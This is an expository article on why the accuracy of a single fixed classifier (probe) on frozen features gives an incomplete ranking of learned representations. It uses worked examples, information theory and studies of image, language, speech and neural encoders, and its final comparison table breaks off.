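# Limits of judging learned representations by the accuracy of one fixed classifier

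## What classifier accuracy on extracted features is meant to measure

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a model, called an encoder, computes for an input such as an image or a sentence. The numbers are called features. In neuroscience, a representation is the activity of a brain area in response to a stimulus, with one number for each recorded neuron or recording site. Encoders learn their features from large collections of data, often without labels. To judge which of two encoders has better features, developers usually train a simple classifier on the features of each and compare how often the two classifiers are right on new examples.

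A classifier used to evaluate extracted features is called a probe. Its accuracy depends on the features, but also on the kind of probe, its settings and the examples available to train it. Evaluators who test the same encoders with different probes may therefore rank them differently.

### The procedure

The evaluator freezes the encoder and runs a labelled dataset through it to get one feature vector per input. The evaluator then splits these vectors into a training set and a test set, fits the probe to the training vectors and their labels, and measures the share of test vectors that the probe classifies correctly. To compare encoders, the evaluator repeats this for each one with the same data and the same kind of probe, then ranks them by accuracy.

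*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a paper on training image encoders, uses a typical procedure. It sets aside 20% of the labelled training images for validation, trains a single linear layer (the probe) for 100 passes through the frozen features of the remaining images, and reports accuracy on a separate test set. It does this five times for each of four separately trained encoders, or twenty runs per condition, because training the encoder and training the probe both involve chance.

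The label can also be a continuous quantity, such as a position. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that control robots, and its probes predict the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it handles. The probes are scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average position. $R^2$ has no lower limit, so the paper reports every value below −1 as −1.

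### The usual probes

Most probes are linear. They compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, which separates two classes with a flat surface (a hyperplane). The set of functions available to a probe is its probe family. The linear support vector machine, logistic regression and ridge regression share the same family but differ in which function they select from it.

The linear support vector machine (SVM) was the standard choice for early deep features. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, write its objective as

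$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i\, w^{\top}x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of training example $i$, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $w$ holds the weights. The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare, and it grows in proportion as the example moves towards the wrong side and beyond. The room to spare is the margin, a band of width $2/\lVert w\rVert$ around the boundary, so small weights mean a wide margin. The constant $C$ sets the price of violating it. A small $C$ means strong regularisation: the SVM accepts some errors on the training examples in return for a wide margin. With a large $C$ it fits the training examples as closely as it can.

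Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(w^{\top}x+b)})$, and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Every example has a nonzero loss, so even easy ones have some influence on the boundary.

Ridge regression minimises $\sum_i (y_i - w^{\top}x_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger regularisation. It predicts numbers, but if the classes are coded as +1 and −1, the sign of the prediction gives the class. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares, the method used for the robot probes.

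The k-nearest-neighbours method stores the training vectors, finds the $k$ closest to a new vector and assigns it the majority label among them. It learns no weights, so every feature counts towards the distance, including features irrelevant to the task that a linear probe could learn to ignore.

Kernels extend the linear methods to curved boundaries. The weighted sum of a trained linear probe can also be written as $f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)+b$, where the new vector $x$ appears only in products with the training vectors $x_i$. Replacing each product with a kernel $k(x_i,x)$, another measure of similarity, gives a nonlinear function with little extra effort. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Ridge regression with this kernel behaves almost like a linear method when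 regularisation is strong, but can fit every training point exactly when it is weak.

Choosing $C$, $\lambda$ or $k$ by results on the test set would inflate the score. Cross-validation avoids this by using only the training data. It divides the data into, for example, five parts, fits the probe on four, checks it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. When labelled data are scarce, the same procedure often supplies the final score too. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* keeps all the frames of one robot episode in the same part, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe could otherwise score well on images it had effectively memorised.

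### Three claims that rest on one number

People use probe accuracy to support three claims about a representation, each of which needs different evidence: that it contains information about the label, that a simple function can extract this information, and that the features will work well in a later application.

The information that a representation $R$ carries about a label $Y$ can be defined precisely as their mutual information, $I(R;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R)$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Astrand, Enel and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Classifiers for Decoding Sensory and Cognitive Information*, give the usual interpretation that accuracy above chance shows that a population of neurons carries reliable information about a variable. This inference is sound, but low accuracy does not establish that the information is absent. Hung, Kreiman and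 colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, call their classifiers' performance a lower bound on the available information. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence of absence, since the property may be present in a form that no linear function can recover.

Information is in any case a poor basis for a ranking. An encoder computes its features from the input, so they cannot hold more information about the label than the input does. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, make this point about the visual system: later stages reformat what the retina supplies and create nothing new. Judged by information alone, raw pixels would tie with or beat every encoder ever trained on them. A result by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)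 summarises, shows where the rest of the score comes from. They split the loss of a probabilistic probe such as logistic regression into

$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(R;Y) + \text{the probe's own error}$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones given the features. Two representations tested on the same labels share $H(Y)$. If their losses differ, either term could be responsible, and the loss by itself does not show which.

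Accuracy bears more directly on the claim about access. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the neural responses to one object seen from many angles as a curved surface in the space of neural activity. In their account, the surfaces of different objects are tangled together early in the visual system, and later become flat and separate enough for one hyperplane to divide them. Linear accuracy measures how far this untangling has progressed. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) uses weak probes for a related reason, because the accuracy of a probe that could build new features might reflect the probe's work rather than the encoder's.

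Information that a classifier can recover from features is not necessarily accessible to other methods. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) trained linear probes to read a two-way distinction from the frozen features of written accounts of experience. Average accuracy was 93.5% for the encoder MPNet, 83.9% for MiniLM and 64.0% for CLIP. Yet a nearest-neighbour search over the same features could return an account from the wrong side of the distinction, even where a trained probe recovered it. An engineer building a search tool on such features would therefore learn little from the probe's accuracy.

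The claim about later use is therefore the hardest to support. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that success on well-curated benchmarks may overstate how robust frozen features are in realistic clinical settings. But a linear probe understates what some image encoders can do, because it normally receives a single summary vector for the whole image. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) points to encoders that instead spread their information over many small patches.

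Probe accuracy is no evidence that the model itself uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise distinguishes carrying information about something from being able to act on it.

### What the score depends on

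Expected accuracy on a given task is a function of at least five things:

$$\text{accuracy} = A(\phi,\ F,\ \lambda,\ n,\ \varepsilon)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the features, including how many there are, $F$ for the probe family, $\lambda$ for the regularisation strength, $n$ for the number of labelled training examples and $\varepsilon$ for noise, meaning both random variation in the feature values and wrong labels. An evaluation usually fixes the last four and compares values of $\phi$. If $\phi_1$ scores above $\phi_2$ at that setting, the result describes the features alone only if the order stays the same at the other settings an evaluator could reasonably have chosen. Otherwise it describes the features combined with one probe family, one regularisation strength and one amount of data. That can still be worth knowing, but it is narrower than a ranking of representations suggests.

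In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) name much the same influences. They object that earlier comparisons between brains and models used classifiers of one fixed complexity, and they propose kernel analysis instead, which measures accuracy at each level of complexity.

Current evaluations set these quantities quite differently. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark of text encoders, trains logistic regression on only 8 to 16 examples per label. *IConE* (2026) uses between 500 and 5,000 medical images. Both *IConE* and *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark built on library catalogue data, leave the penalty at its software default. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) uses nearest neighbours instead of logistic regression.

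Each study treats every encoder the same way, and authors often defend their choices on that ground. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) trained its probes for 20 passes through the data instead of the customary 90 to save computation, and calls the comparison fair because both methods had the same schedule. The comparison is fair in that neither method got extra training, but the methods might rank differently after 90 passes, since features that take longer to fit lose more from the cut.

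### Where the practice came from

Before deep learning, computer vision systems commonly paired hand-built features with a separately trained classifier, often an SVM. Neuroscientists adopted the same approach to study recordings of neurons. Hung and colleagues recorded from more than 300 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the area at the end of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, in two macaques. A regularised linear classifier given the responses of 256 sites sorted objects into eight categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With 100 sites, accuracy was 81%, an early sign that it depends heavily on the number of features.

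Researchers then replaced the hand-built features with deep ones but kept the classifier. Razavian and colleagues took 4,096 features from OverFeat, a network trained to classify photographs, and fitted linear SVMs to them for tasks OverFeat was not trained on. On a set of 200 bird species, this gave 53.3% accuracy, compared with 17.3% for an SVM on hand-built shape and colour features. They concluded that anyone with a new recognition method should compare it with a simple classifier on generic deep features. Alain and Bengio later used linear classifiers to track how information passes through a network layer by layer. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a linear classifier on the final layer alone, to measure how well a linear function can separate the classes there.

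The practice remains common. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on Meta's family of image encoders, includes linear probe results on twelve small datasets, where its largest model averages 93.0%. The rival encoders SigLIP and AM-RADIOv2.5 reach 93.7% and 93.9%. These differences are so small that even a modest effect of the probe could change the order near the top. In neuroscience, *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* decodes objects from IT recordings using logistic regression with default settings.

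### The case for a fixed probe

The simplest argument for probing is that it saves compute. The encoder processes each input only once, and the evaluator can then store the features and train probes on them without running the encoder again. *CanViT* (2026) trained new probes this way for five of the DINOv3 encoders. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, adjusts the whole encoder to every task, which is starting to take too much compute for the largest models. It also changes the features being tested, whereas probing leaves them unchanged. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) calls linear probing a strict measure of quality for this reason. It is right that the encoder gets no help from further training, but the claim goes too far if it means that the probe has no influence on the result.

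A shared procedure also makes results comparable across laboratories. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) attributes the reputation of MTEB, the benchmark that *MMTEB* extends, to its fixed datasets and metrics, which stop developers from hand-picking the results they report for each model. The same problem would return if researchers could each choose the probe that most flattered their model. A fixed probe also does not necessarily mislead. When Cadieu and colleagues used a linear SVM to repeat their comparison of networks and neurons, the results were similar to those of kernel analysis.

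A linear probe may also resemble whatever uses the features next. A neuron that receives input from inferior temporal (IT) cortex could compute a weighted sum and fire above a threshold, which is what a linear classifier does. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, tested this against behaviour. They measured how well 104 people did on 64 object recognition tests and recorded the responses of monkey neurons to the same images. Learned weighted sums of IT firing rates predicted which tests people found easy and which hard. Sums over pixels or earlier visual areas predicted this badly, and more elaborate ways of reading the IT responses did no better than the weighted sums. This strongly supports the linear readout as a model of one brain area on one kind of task, but it may not hold for other areas. Hung and colleagues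 had already cautioned that the brain need not use the same decoding method as the experimenter.

With artificial encoders, the evaluation procedure sometimes exactly matches how the features are used. *The Embedder's Dilemma* uses nearest neighbours to compare complete systems as people would deploy them. A company that sorts its customers' messages with a small classifier on frozen text features follows the same procedure in its product as in the evaluation. For that company, accuracy measured with the same classifier and a similar number of labelled messages is very nearly what it cares about.

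## How the classifier's assumptions enter the score

Every learner has an inductive bias, which makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In a probe, this bias comes from the probe family and from the penalty on large weights, and the scale of the features determines how strongly that penalty constrains the probe. Two examples, small enough to work out by hand, show that these choices can change accuracy by about 50 percentage points without changing the information in the features.

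### Example 1: a missing product

Suppose a representation has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The label is the sign of $x_1x_2$, so it is positive when the two features have the same sign. The features determine the label completely, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit, the maximum for a balanced binary label.

A linear probe still scores 50%. Any line through the origin gives opposite predictions for $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(-x_1, -x_2)$, which have the same label, so exactly one of the two predictions is right. An off-centre line can get about two thirds of the points right, but the usual training methods usually miss it. Neither feature correlates with the label, so with enough data least squares and logistic regression set both weights close to zero, and the resulting predictions are right half the time on average.

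Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature raises the linear probe's accuracy to 100%, because the probe can put all its weight on that feature. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the original two features determine the product. A kernel method that measures similarity by $(x_i^{\top}x)^2$ computes such products implicitly, so it can separate the classes in either representation. The enlarged representation therefore scores 50 percentage points higher than the original with the linear probe, but the two score the same with the kernel probe.

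### Example 2: faint signal, loud noise

Here one feature carries the label and the other carries nothing. In the faint version, the signal feature is +0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, and the noise feature varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10. In the loud version, the signal is multiplied by 100 and the noise divided by 100, which gives ±10 and 0.1. Either version can be converted exactly into the other. With 100 training examples, the approximate accuracies are:

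| Probe | Faint signal (±0.1, noise 10) | Loud signal (±10, noise 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 63% | 100% |
| Linear SVM, $C = 0.01$ | 51% | 100% |
| Linear SVM, $C = 10$ | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary least squares | 100% | 100% |

The nearest-neighbour method classifies by distance. In the faint version, examples of opposite classes differ by only 0.2 in the signal, while two random examples typically differ by about 11 in the noise, so the nearest neighbour is mostly whichever example has a similar noise value. Accuracy is close to 50% with 10 training examples and reaches about 97% with 1,000, because the examples are then close enough together for a difference of 0.2 to matter. In the loud version, every example of the right class is far closer than any example of the wrong one.

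To meet the margin with the faint signal alone, the SVM needs a weight of 10 on it, which adds $\tfrac12 \cdot 10^2 = 50$ to the objective it minimizes. With $C = 0.01$, leaving the weighted sum at zero for all 100 examples adds only $0.01 \cdot 100 = 1$. The SVM therefore keeps the signal weight at 0.1 or less, so the signal adds at most 0.01 to the weighted sum. Chance correlations in the training data give the noise feature enough weight to add around 0.6, so the noise determines almost every prediction. In the loud version, a signal weight of 0.1 meets the margin and adds only 0.005 to the objective, and the same SVM makes no mistakes. With $C = 10$, leaving the faint examples at zero would add 1,000, so the SVM puts a large weight on the faint signal instead.

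Whether a given $C$ regularises strongly or weakly depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 has the same effect on the SVM as multiplying $C$ by 100.

Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so rescaling a feature doesn't change its predictions. The fitted weight is 10 when the feature is a tenth of the label and 0.1 when it is ten times the label. Logistic regression without a penalty can also represent the same decision boundaries at either scale. But its training usually starts with zero weights and stops after a fixed number of passes over the data, which favours features with large values in much the same way as a penalty would.

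Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) encountered this effect with real features in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They compared a DINOv3 image encoder with an untrained copy of the same network, using ridge regression to predict the positions of objects in drawings. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty restricted them much more. With a fixed penalty, the untrained network reached an $R^2$ of 0.33 and the trained one 0.88. When they chose the penalty for each network by cross-validation, the scores were 0.66 and 0.91. The trained network still scored higher, but the fixed penalty had caused more than half of the original gap.

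The usual remedy is to standardise the features, giving each a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) does this before training a linear probe with no regularisation penalty, to avoid tuning the probe's learning rate for each encoder. According to *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024), normalising can greatly raise the accuracy of linear and nearest-neighbour probes on encoders with unscaled features, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, but makes no difference for others, such as DINO. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) recommends normalising as standard practice, partly because it makes the rankings from the two kinds of probe more consistent.

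Standardising replaces one assumption with another. It gives a feature that barely varies, and may contain only noise, the same spread as every other feature. It also removes all difference between the faint and loud versions above, which is appropriate if later users will standardise too. But someone who plans to run a nearest-neighbour search on the unstandardised features would benefit from knowing which version they have.

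### Why an unlimited probe is no escape

If restrictions on the probe distort the score, an evaluator might try to remove them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made the best-known argument for doing so in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They held that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic label. Because a probe's own error lowers the estimate, they argued that evaluators should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

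The trouble, as already noted, is that mutual information never favours an encoder over its own input. The formal statement is the data processing inequality: if an encoder computes features $Z=\phi(X)$ from an input $X$, then for any label $Y$

$$I(Y;Z)\ \le\ I(Y;X).$$

The proof expands the information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z).$$

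The representation $Z=\phi(X)$ is computed from the input $X$, so it adds no information about the label $Y$ once $X$ is known, and $I(Y;Z\mid X)=0$. The chain rule then gives $I(Y;X)=I(Y;Z)+I(Y;X\mid Z)$. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X)$. The same holds for accuracy, because a probe $f$ on the features computes $f(\phi(x))$, which is a function of the input that an unlimited probe on the raw input could also compute. With unlimited probes and enough data to train them, raw inputs therefore score at least as well as any representation.

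Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the language model BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle a sentence can be recovered from its vectors, and the two carry exactly the same information about grammar.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes also fall short of the ideal and add errors to the estimates. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks of varying depth and size and kept the best. They compared BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot carry less information about a word's part of speech than the word alone does. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher than the one for fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish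 it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the label. They attribute these theoretically impossible results to the finite training data.

Encoders with identical information can also differ greatly in usefulness. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, trained encoders on the top halves of images of handwritten digits. They used an invertible network, so the input could always be reconstructed from the features and every encoder had the same mutual information with the input. A linear classifier was about 85% accurate on the raw pixels. It did better on the features from some of the invertible encoders, and much worse on those from an encoder trained to make it fail.

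Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) add two practical objections in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Mutual information ignores how many examples a learner would need to find the relationship between features and label, and how much computation it would take to use that relationship. For example, an intercepted encrypted message about the enemy's plan has high mutual information with that plan, even if nobody can break the cipher.

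The probe must therefore be restricted, and the evaluator has to justify the restriction. Hewitt and Liang propose testing each kind of probe on a control task in which every word has a randomly assigned label. A good probe would do much better on the real task than on the control, which suggests that it is not just memorising words. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also doubt that a probe's design shows how simple it is, because a neural network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough. But they concede that simple probes may reveal whether information is arranged so that later users can easily exploit it, and they call for a rigorous definition of that ease.

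The intended use of a representation can justify the choice of probe more directly. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues first specify the probe, for example a linear one, and then prove what a representation must satisfy for that probe to reach perfect accuracy on a whole class of tasks. Usable information similarly counts only what a stated probe family can extract. Both definitions include the probe family, so the result explicitly depends on both the features and the probe.

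### Dividing the error between encoder and probe

Even after choosing a probe family, an evaluator can benefit from knowing where the errors come from. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) split the error of a linear probe into four parts. They estimated each part on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without retraining any encoder. They changed only which images they used to train and test the probe.

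| Part of the error | Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The network design cannot do the task at all | Training error of a network of the same design trained with labels |
| Usability | The probe family cannot separate the classes in the features | The probe's training error, minus the approximation error |
| Probe generalisation | The probe has limited labelled data | Error on images seen by the encoder but not the probe, minus the probe's training error |
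| Encoder generalisation | The encoder has limited pretraining data | Error on entirely new images, minus error on images seen only by the encoder |

The four parts add up to the ordinary test error. Two extreme encoders illustrate the middle rows. If an encoder gives every image the same vector, the probe performs equally badly on training images and new ones, so all of its error is usability error. If an encoder gives each image its own feature, a linear probe fits the training data perfectly but learns nothing that applies to new images.

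Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders from seven years of research. Poor usability was the largest source of error in the early encoders, but this error fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. After that, probe generalisation was the largest source. Approximation error was negligible and encoder generalisation error was small. So by 2023, the features of the best encoders mostly allowed a good linear solution, and the remaining difficulty was finding it from a finite number of labels.

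Encoders that did well on one of the two main parts of the error tended to do worse on the other. Features from a SwAV encoder were more usable than those from an MSN encoder, but a probe trained on them generalised less well. SwAV led by 76% to 74% with all the ImageNet labels, but MSN led by 63% to 37% with three labelled images per class. A single accuracy figure would have hidden one of these results. A formula with two fitted parameters predicted performance from the estimated errors and the number of labels, explaining 94% of the variation in held-out settings.

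The decomposition still depends on the probe's assumptions, because usability error is defined relative to a probe family. In Example 1, the original features would have a usability error of 50 points with a linear probe and none with a quadratic kernel. The decomposition can also attribute errors caused by regularisation to the features. In the faint version of Example 2, the SVM with $C=0.01$ makes many mistakes on its training data, and these would count as usability error even though a line separates the classes perfectly. Dubois and colleagues tuned their probes well, which limits this problem. Their estimates also require the probe's training images to come from the encoder's pretraining data, which rules out many realistic applications. Their conclusions about what makes encoders better come from comparing existing models that differ in many ways, so they are not evidence of cause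 and effect.

### Linear success and linear representation

Researchers often conclude from a successful linear probe that the encoder represents the property linearly, as a main direction along which its features vary. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that probe success is neither sufficient nor necessary evidence for this.

High linear-probe accuracy is insufficient evidence of a good representation because a large enough set of features makes almost anything linearly readable. For sufficiently smooth targets, random features that have learned nothing provably support a linear readout of any desired precision, provided there are enough of them. If the target is a product of inputs, for example, a linear probe only needs that product to be somewhere among the features, and a big enough random collection of nonlinear functions is likely to contain something that approximates it.

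Their stricter notion, a linear world model, requires most of the variation in the features to be a linear function of the factors of interest, such as the positions of objects. They propose three tests for it. The main one, reverse predictivity, turns the probe round and predicts the features from the factors $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)-\hat\phi(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)-\mathbb{E}\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

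Here $\hat\phi(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the features. A linear probe recovers the label perfectly in both versions of Example 2, but the label accounts for 0.01% of the feature variance in the faint version and 99.99% in the loud one. The second test, spectral concentration, measures how far the features' main directions of variation are linear functions of the factors. The third test trains a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another.

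Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation where they knew the answer. Two hidden numbers passed through a fixed set of random waves and then through a small neural network. With 1,024 features, a linear probe recovered the hidden numbers perfectly from both trained and untrained networks. Reverse predictivity, however, was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to output the numbers, and 0.99 for one trained with an added penalty on large weights.

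The next tests used real encoders and drawings of four people and two animals in two styles. The DINOv3 encoder had a reverse predictivity of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for its untrained copy. A linear function of the twelve position coordinates could explain at most about 61% of the variance in the encoder's features, and the coordinates explained about a third of that maximum. When the style changed, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Pretraining had evidently added structure, but the result was far from a linear world model. The shares of the maximum were similar on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes.

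The two directions of prediction can rank encoders in opposite orders. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, ordinary probe performance rose from an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A large general-purpose encoder represents many things besides the positions of a few figures, and all of them lower its reverse predictivity, so the drop is not a reason to choose the smallest model.

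The tests have other weaknesses. On dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, the untrained DINOv3 network had a reverse predictivity of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, because position and size explain much of the variation in such plain images and an untrained network's features stay close to its input. In two of six comparisons on simple benchmarks, the winner depended on how the factors were coded as numbers. On the style test, an untrained CLIP network transferred almost as well as the trained one, so that test is not decisive either. Kutluozen and colleagues say that reverse predictivity is better used to check a claim about how features are organised, and should not be read as a score of encoder quality.

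A linear probe can also fail on a representation that is linear. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a model that stores more concepts than it has features by giving each concept a direction and adding up the directions of those present. The features are a linear function of the concepts, but no linear function can fully recover all the concepts from the features. If only a few concepts are present at a time, a nonlinear method can still work out which ones. For a million concepts with 100 present at once, they calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 features and linear recovery about 20,000. These figures are rough because they treat the unknown constants in both formulas as 1, but a language model with a typical 4,096 features falls well between them. In such a model, every linear probe might miss a concept that is present in linear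 form.

### Probes that predict well and steer badly

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether a network uses the direction that a probe finds. They changed the network's internal features along that direction and checked whether the output changed as it should. The result depended heavily on regularisation.

The reason lies in how ridge regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the features (the uncorrelated directions into which their variation can be divided), the weight is

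$$w=\frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the covariance with the target in the training data, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction and $n$ is the number of examples. Even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Without a penalty, dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves a weight in proportion to $1/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as the direction becomes quieter. The probe ends up dominated by directions in which the features hardly vary. With a penalty, the weights on very quiet directions shrink towards zero instead.

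In one test, Emneby and colleagues used the language model Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They replaced the component of one person's features along the probe's direction with the same component of another person's features. If the model uses that direction, its prediction of the birth decade should move towards the second person's. The error was 13.7 with the direction from ordinary least squares, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the direction from ridge regression. A method that searches directly for directions that change the output achieved 6.4. The ridge direction lay within 26 degrees of the one this method found, while the least-squares direction was 85 degrees away.

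Testing on new data does not reliably expose the problem. It did for Llama, where the least-squares probe had an error of 0.38 on unseen people, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence, the least-squares probe predicted unseen cases about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though changing the features along its directions had almost no effect on the output. An evaluator who picked the regularisation strength by test accuracy would have chosen the least-squares probe, which does not help explain how the network works.

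Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using the same intervention test on which they report its success, so some of its advantage comes from selection. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since they chose from only about a dozen penalties and fitted every direction for prediction alone. The theory explains why probes without a penalty go wrong, but does not guarantee that a penalty finds the right direction. It also covers only the prediction of continuous quantities, whereas most probes are classifiers. In the experiments, Llama was the only large model tested.

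In Example 2, ordinary least squares was the safest choice because the quiet feature happened to contain the signal. In these networks, the same insensitivity to scale led it to rely on quiet directions that the network does not use. Whether a learner should rely on small features depends on what they contain and on what the probe is for, and the training data alone may not determine either.

### When linear accessibility is what matters

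Defenders of the linear probe can accept most of this and reply that they want to know how well a linear function can predict the label from the features, not to measure information or internal organisation. For that purpose, the probe's main assumption is part of what they want to test. Someone who will train a linear classifier on frozen features is better off with the enlarged representation in Example 1, even though the original features contain the same information, because a linear classifier cannot extract it from them.

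The reply is sound for anyone whose later use closely resembles the evaluation, but that requires more than using the same probe family. In the faint version of Example 2, two SVMs with the same features and the same 100 examples scored 51% and 100%, so describing features as "linearly accessible" is incomplete without specifying the penalty, the scaling and the amount of data.

The reply also does not apply to people who will use the features in another way. Dubois and colleagues point out that encoders such as MAE, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, do poorly with linear probes but well after fine-tuning. They attribute this to high usability error, meaning that the encoders keep the information but do not arrange it so that a linear function can use it. A developer who intends to fine-tune would be wrong to reject these encoders because of their linear probe scores.

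Even with a linear probe, the raw input sometimes scores highest. On the drawings of people and animals, Kutluozen and colleagues found that ridge regression on small versions of the images, with 3,072 pixel values each, predicted the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995. None of the pretrained encoders exceeded 0.93. Someone who only needs positions in such drawings can therefore do without an encoder, but an encoder is the better choice for more realistic images. On MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm, the same pixel method reached 0.64 and DINOv3 reached 0.85.

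## When a different classifier gives a different ranking

The two small examples above were built to show that changing the probe can reorder representations. Researchers have tested whether this happens with real encoders by keeping the encoders frozen and changing only the probe, on speech, photographs, blood cells, DNA and brain recordings. Different probes sometimes gave nearly identical rankings and sometimes almost unrelated ones.

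### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Most of these studies measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. If no two encoders tie, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of encoders and $d_i$ is the number of places that encoder $i$ moves between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

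*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026), a benchmark of DNA models, ranked 11 models by their average score with logistic regression as the probe, and again with a small neural network. Three pairs of neighbours swapped places: second and third, eighth and ninth, and tenth and eleventh. Six models moved by one place each, so the squared rank differences add up to 6, and Spearman's $\rho$ between the two rankings is $1 - 36/1320 = 0.97$.

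The rank correlation $\rho$ ignores the size of the gaps between models, so a swap between two models 0.002 apart counts as much as a swap between two models 10 points apart. It also gives the top place no special weight. If two rankings of nine encoders differ only in the order of the best two, $\rho$ is still 0.98. It is also imprecise when there are few encoders. Two random orderings of nine give a $\rho$ of at least 0.7 or at most −0.7 about one time in twenty.

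### Speech encoders

The best-known demonstration that the probe matters is *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023). SUPERB, then the main benchmark for speech encoders, prescribes one probe for each task. Zaiem and colleagues tested nine encoders on seven tasks with probes of the kind SUPERB uses, and then replaced the probe for every task. The encoders were the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, plus DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT.

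| Task | Usual probe | Replacement | Average score, usual → replacement | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing read English (LibriSpeech) | Recurrent network | Conformer | 5.8% → 6.5% word errors | 0.97 |
| Transcribing spontaneous English (Buckeye) | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | 34.2% → 32.4% word errors | 0.56 |
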